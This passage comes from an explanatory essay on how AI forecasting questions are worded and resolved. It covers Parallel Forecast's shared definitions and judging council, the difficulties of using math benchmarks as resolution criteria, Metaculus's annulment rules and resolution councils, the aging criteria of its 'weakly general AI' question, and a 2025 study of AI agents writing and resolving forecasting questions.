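The question's title could also be read as referring to real exams. Saxton and colleagues gave their Transformer 40 questions from British exams for 16-year-olds, leaving out those with graphs, tables or other figures. It got 14 right, or 35 per cent, which they equated to an E grade. A score of 70 per cent would have required 28 correct answers. They had not expected models trained on their generated problems to do well on real exams, where the wording varies much more. One of their trained models correctly answered 68 to "Calculate 17 * 4." but answered 69 when they removed the full stop.

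By the end of 2020, the answer could have been yes or no depending on which test the resolver chose. "By 2021" could also include 2021 itself, but the extra year would not have settled which test to use. *Enhancing Neural Mathematical Reasoning by Abductive Combination with Symbolic Library* (2022) reports a score above 70 per cent on extrapolation, with 77.3 per cent for a system that combined a neural network with a library of symbolic operations. A resolver would also have had to decide whether that system was a "neural model".

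Lagerros and Goldhaber acknowledged that one weakness remained. The best score on a benchmark may overstate progress because the winning model has fitted the benchmark rather than mastered the subject. They had no good general remedy. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, met a version of this problem when they trained larger Transformers on problems from the same generator. The easiest settings produce only about a thousand different problems, so a model sees each one many times and may memorise it. The researchers also had not removed the interpolation test problems from their training data, whereas the extrapolation problems were entirely separate. Extrapolation scores would therefore have been a safer basis for the question.

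Route 3 would have given the experts a harder comparison. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) introduced 12,500 problems from high school competitions in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. They regarded the DeepMind problems as routine calculation that large Transformers could mostly solve, but the models they tested on their own problems scored 3.0 to 6.9 per cent. A computer science PhD student who disliked mathematics got 40 per cent on a small sample, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90 per cent. A score well below 70 per cent on these problems could be as impressive as 70 per cent on DeepMind's, but the experts would have had to decide how far below.

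Route 2 would have required judges to decide what a competent lab could do. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that, on existing trends, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters (adjustable numbers) to reach 40 per cent on their problems, and concluded that progress would probably need new algorithms. In September 2024 OpenAI's o1 model scored about 95 per cent. But o1 may have depended on methods that nobody had developed by 2021, so its score doesn't show what a lab could have done then. A panel's verdict on the 2021 question would have been hard to check even with hindsight, so forecasters would have had little evidence of how accurate their judges were.

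## What use was made of the tools, and how questions are resolved now

### Signs of use

In October 2025, six years after its launch, the Dictionary had no stable release, and Parallel's website still displayed version 0.3.0. Lagerros and Goldhaber wrote in the site's FAQ that David Manheim was "currently actively working" on the Dictionary, but the sentence is undated and may be years old. The request form for the AI Forecasting Resolution Council was still online in February 2025. Neither page is evidence that anyone was still working on either project, because web pages often stay online after the projects they describe have ended.

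Any other project that adopted the Dictionary could have tagged its questions [ai-dict] or listed them under the relevant entries on Parallel. No entry in version 0.3.0 lists a question, but tagging was voluntary and somebody had to add the listings by hand. An author could also borrow the definition of "automatable" without citing the Dictionary, and a project could keep its requests to the Council private. A lack of public traces would therefore not show that nobody used the tools. It would be stronger evidence that the Dictionary did not become the Schelling point its founders hoped for, since people have little reason to converge on a set of definitions if they can't see anyone else using it.

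*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, examines how the fund's grants turned out, including those from the round in which Lagerros received $27,000. Sempere rated 11 of 23 grants at least as successful as expected and 6 less successful, and found very little information about the other 6. Only two assessments are public, and neither concerns Lagerros. Sempere kept the rest private, partly to spare grantees whose risky projects had failed, and did not assess five further grants because of perceived conflicts of interest. Lagerros's grant could be in any of these groups. Sempere's finding that some grantees with little to show online had unpublished or hard-to-find work is relevant here.

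*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* describes a common pattern in which someone starts a forecasting project and it ends when they move on to other topics. The examples include Metaculus's AI Progress Tournament but not Parallel Forecast. The pattern might explain why Parallel Forecast's work stopped, since the venture depended on two people, one of them living on a grant for about a year, but this is a guess, not a reported cause.

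### New definitions in 2023

*AI safety forecasting questions*, also known as the *Long list of AI questions*, appeared on 6 December 2023 and is a much longer collection than Parallel's database. Open Philanthropy commissioned it from David Mathers, Gavin Leech, Misha Yagudin and Sempere because it wanted more accurate models of AI progress. The four writers ran into the same difficulties as Lagerros and Goldhaber, and they too wrote shared definitions and proposed a panel of judges.

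They defined a "leading lab" as one that, in the last two years, has carried out a training run using at least a hundredth as much computing as the largest ever at the time. They defined a floating point operation (FLOP), the usual unit of computing work, as one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two decimal numbers, however many bits each number has. This settles two questions that *Hurdles* raises. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, and arithmetic on 8-bit numbers counts the same as arithmetic on 64-bit ones.

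The price of computing is harder to determine. According to *Hurdles*, the AI company Inflection raised $1 billion from Nvidia and Microsoft and paid $1 billion back to them for chips and data centres, so the real price of the computing is unclear. The same uncertainty affects dollar limits, such as the $10,000 in Lagerros and Goldhaber's StarCraft question.

The four authors also defined the automation of labour differently from Parallel. They asked how many fewer hours in total people would need to work in the year of resolution than in 2023 to produce the same kinds of output, or close substitutes. Ordering screens at McDonald's count as replacing waiters, even though a waiter may be more attentive. Parallel allowed such high costs that a job could count as automatable decades before the number of hours fell at all. The later definition is closer to what interests economists, but the authors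 admitted that resolving a question with it might take a small research project.

Many of their questions resolve to the "best estimate" of a "resolution council". One asks how much the Chinese government will spend on training AI models between 2024 and 2040. They thought the government probably wouldn't disclose the sum, so the council would have to estimate it in good faith. Another asks how much less computing it will take to match the best performance of April 2023. If a result needed C₁ operations then and C₂ later, the number of halvings is log₂(C₁/C₂), so a fall to one eighth is three halvings. The council would estimate the average number of halvings across a database of benchmarks.

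The authors had doubts about using a council for one of their most important questions, how much risk of extinction or permanent takeover would come from training much larger models. The judges "wouldn't necessarily have more information than other forecasters", so their verdict would be another forecast. The council was also hypothetical, and someone would have had to find people willing to do the work.

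### How Metaculus resolves a question

Metaculus' FAQ defines some terms for question writers to use, which applies the Dictionary's idea to a single site. Otherwise, Metaculus prefers to repeat terms in each question, and moderators who follow its *Question Approval Checklist* avoid criteria that depend on another Metaculus question. Repeating the terms makes questions longer, but forecasters who read them again may notice an ambiguity. Lagerros and Goldhaber saw this rereading as a burden that shared definitions would remove. It is probably worth the effort while a definition is new, but mostly wasted once hundreds of forecasters have tested it.

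Only the site's administrators can resolve public questions. They follow the written resolution criteria wherever possible, and compare the criteria to a legal contract that forecasters accept by taking part. If the wording is faulty, the administrators may clarify it while the question is open, preferably early, when forecasters can still adjust with little effect on their scores. Anyone who first complains after a question has closed needs stronger evidence.

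Metaculus rejects questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless it considers them important enough. It also recommends the clairvoyance test of Philip Tetlock, the political scientist behind the Good Judgment Project. A question passes if someone who could see the future could say definitely whether its criteria came true. Metaculus thinks that "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" would do poorly on this test because it is unclear how to define an AI's goal, and it suggests asking several narrower questions in such cases. Lagerros and Goldhaber's counterfactual questions would also do poorly, because a clairvoyant who saw that nobody had built a certain Othello program could not see whether somebody could have.

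Since April 2023, administrators have had two ways to close a question without scoring it. They resolve it as ambiguous if the facts are unclear, for example because news reports conflict, and annul it if the facts are clear but the question didn't fit them. One question asked whether Facebook would introduce a feature to explain its news feed recommendations before 2026. The question's author didn't know that Facebook had already done so when the question opened. It was resolved as ambiguous, although it looks like a case for annulment under the current definitions.

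Some questions can resolve "yes" but have no clear way to resolve "no". Suppose administrators scored such a question if the event happened and annulled it otherwise. A forecaster who thought the event had probability q and submitted p would then have an expected Brier penalty of q(1 − p)², which is smallest when p is 1, even if q is only 5 per cent. This incentive is the reverse of that in the question about the end of the world, where the lowest possible forecast was best. Metaculus lists this kind of imbalance among its reasons for annulling a question.

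Following a question's wording can produce an answer that everyone knows is wrong. Gil describes a contract on the betting site Tradesports about whether North Korea would launch a missile. The rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. North Korea launched the missile, but the department would not confirm it, so the contract resolved negatively. Traders had apparently bet on the launch itself, and Gil thinks the outcome hurt mainly them, while the people who had asked the question still got useful information. If the traders had foreseen that the department would not confirm a launch, they would have bet on that instead, and the askers would have learned little about missiles.

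Letting an arbiter follow the spirit of the question avoids this but has its own difficulties. In 2016 two people bet on whether a restaurant would regularly sell a cultured meat product for less than $100 by the end of 2021. They needed an arbiter to settle what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" meant, and even after deciding, the arbiter wasn't certain the decision was right. Gil suggests that some room for judgement may be useful when nobody can write precise criteria that match a question's purpose, as long as forecasters trust the arbiter.

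### Metaculus Resolution Councils

Metaculus appoints judges, in what it calls Metaculus Resolution Councils, for a few questions that it thinks could be in the top 1 per cent for impact. A council can be a single person, and its purpose is to make an ambiguous outcome less likely.

| | The Council (2019) | Metaculus Resolution Councils |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | At least five AI researchers | One or more people named in the resolution criteria |
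| Questions | Any project's AI questions that written rules could not settle | Metaculus's most important questions, on any subject |
| Task | Vote on the request, including requests for an opinion | Find the answer that best fits the question and its criteria |
| Organiser's role | Parallel chose the requests and wrote the briefings | Metaculus may replace a judge who is unavailable |

The 2019 Council was more independent than Metaculus's, because Parallel was separate from most of the platforms it hoped to serve, while Metaculus both runs the question and chooses any replacement judge. Forecasters on Metaculus can at least see who the judges are before they take part. But if the council is one person, forecasters can also study that person's opinions, and no other judges can outvote a mistaken one.

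Metaculus Resolution Councils share a name with the 2019 Council, but their task is different. Forecasting projects could ask the 2019 Council how promising a research agenda looked, a question with no criteria beyond the members' opinions. Metaculus Resolution Councils start from written criteria and settle what those leave open, so forecasters usually have less to guess about the judges.

Metaculus also needs far fewer verdicts. If just one in a hundred of Lagerros and Goldhaber's 1,400 uncertainties had needed a verdict, there would have been 14, slightly more than one of the Council's quarterly batches. Using one judge avoids having to bring five researchers together.

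Lagerros and Goldhaber had run their own version of Metaculus, so the idea could have passed from one project to the other. But the name is weak evidence for that, and Metaculus doesn't credit Parallel when it explains its councils.

### Fixed criteria and "weakly general" AI

One long-running Metaculus question shows how fixed criteria age. Since 2020 it has asked when developers will announce the first "weakly general" AI, meaning a single unified system that can do four things:

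- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize, an award for programs that judges mistake for people in conversation;
- score at least 90 per cent on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US university admissions exam, using only images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data;
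- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The Loebner contest has not run since 2019, so administrators would have to decide which other tests are close enough. The limit on SAT papers is now hard to check, because developers train language models on large parts of the web and rarely fully list the training data. A model could therefore answer every question on the exam and still not qualify. The Atari condition creates a trivial pathway like the one in the Angry Birds question, since even a very capable system doesn't count until somebody has it learn the game within the time limit.

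The system must also meet all four conditions, so the date depends on whichever is met last. If each condition independently had a 90 per cent chance of being met by a certain year, the chance of all four being met would be about 66 per cent. The conditions are probably not independent, which would raise the figure, but a forecast for this question could still depend mostly on when a system meets the condition about an old video game.

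*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that on 31 October 2022 Metaculus gave a 50 per cent chance of weakly general AI by 2028. On the same date, superforecasters in a tournament on existential risk gave only about a 1 per cent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed. Their question depended on Bostrom's judgement, while Metaculus's depended on a list of tests. The forecasters were also different people, so the wording explains only part of the gap. Quoting either figure as "the forecast for AGI" would have been very misleading.

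### Resolution by AI

AI may eventually take over some of the administrators' work. In December 2023 Metaculus (2023) opened the question *By what year will AI resolve binary questions on Metaculus?* A year later the forecast was a 75 per cent chance by 2030 and a 90 per cent chance by 2035.

Bosse and colleagues had AI systems both write and resolve questions. They started with 2,500 short texts, mostly news articles, and used AI agents that could search the web to draft up to seven rough questions from each. Other agents added precise resolution criteria, which produced 14,073 questions. Further agents checked each question for quality, ambiguity and whether an AI could resolve it, and only questions with the top rating on all three passed. After these checks and the removal of duplicates, 1,499 questions remained, about one in nine. The whole process took six days in the autumn of 2025,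 and the questions concerned events up to the end of that year.

In January 2026 three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro researched the answer to each question. They disagreed on 131, and for those the researchers added a fourth agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, to break the tie. The system resolved 436 questions as "yes" and 1,058 as "no", and annulled 5.

An expert forecaster then carefully resolved 100 of the questions, chosen at random, and found four mistakes by the system. It had answered two questions wrongly and failed to annul two others. The expert annulled three questions in all, because the necessary data were unavailable. From these results, Bosse and colleagues estimated that 4.9 per cent of the system's resolutions were wrong and that 3.9 per cent of its questions needed annulment. The estimates are not exactly 4 and 3 per cent because the statistical method in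 effect adds two imaginary questions to the sample, one with the fault and one without, which gives 5/102 and 4/102.

Bosse and colleagues compared the annulment rate with Metaculus's historical rate of about 8 per cent and concluded that their questions were at least as good as human-written ones. With only 100 checked questions, however, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 8.4 per cent, which includes Metaculus's figure. All of their questions ended within about three months, whereas many Metaculus questions run for years, which leaves more time for a data source to disappear or an assumption to fail. In a separate check, expert forecasters rejected 12 of 149 generated questions, or 8 per cent, as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. Bosse and colleagues did not compare their error rate with Metaculus's.

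The resolver's main weakness was that it rarely identified faulty questions. If 3.9 per cent of the 1,499 questions needed annulment, it should have annulled about 58, but it annulled 5. The Gemini agents would have annulled none, partly because they tended to rely on snippets from search results without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. They also had trouble establishing that something had not happened. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. The answer was in a database that the agents could not easily search, and they got it wrong. Tie-breaking doesn't help when the first three agents make the same mistake, because the fourth is used only when they disagree.

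Even so, the system could save a lot of time. Even with help from AI, the expert needed an average of 13 minutes per question, just inside Metaculus's limit of 15. At that rate, one person would need about 325 hours to resolve all 1,499. The system had also produced more questions in six days than Lagerros and Goldhaber's lowest estimate of how many AI forecasting needed. But Bosse and colleagues sorted the questions into 12 topics, none of which was AI, and they had kept only those that an agent rated, with very high confidence, as resolvable by searching the web. That filter would probably have removed the question about Othello, because the web has no direct record of what a lab could have built if it had tried.
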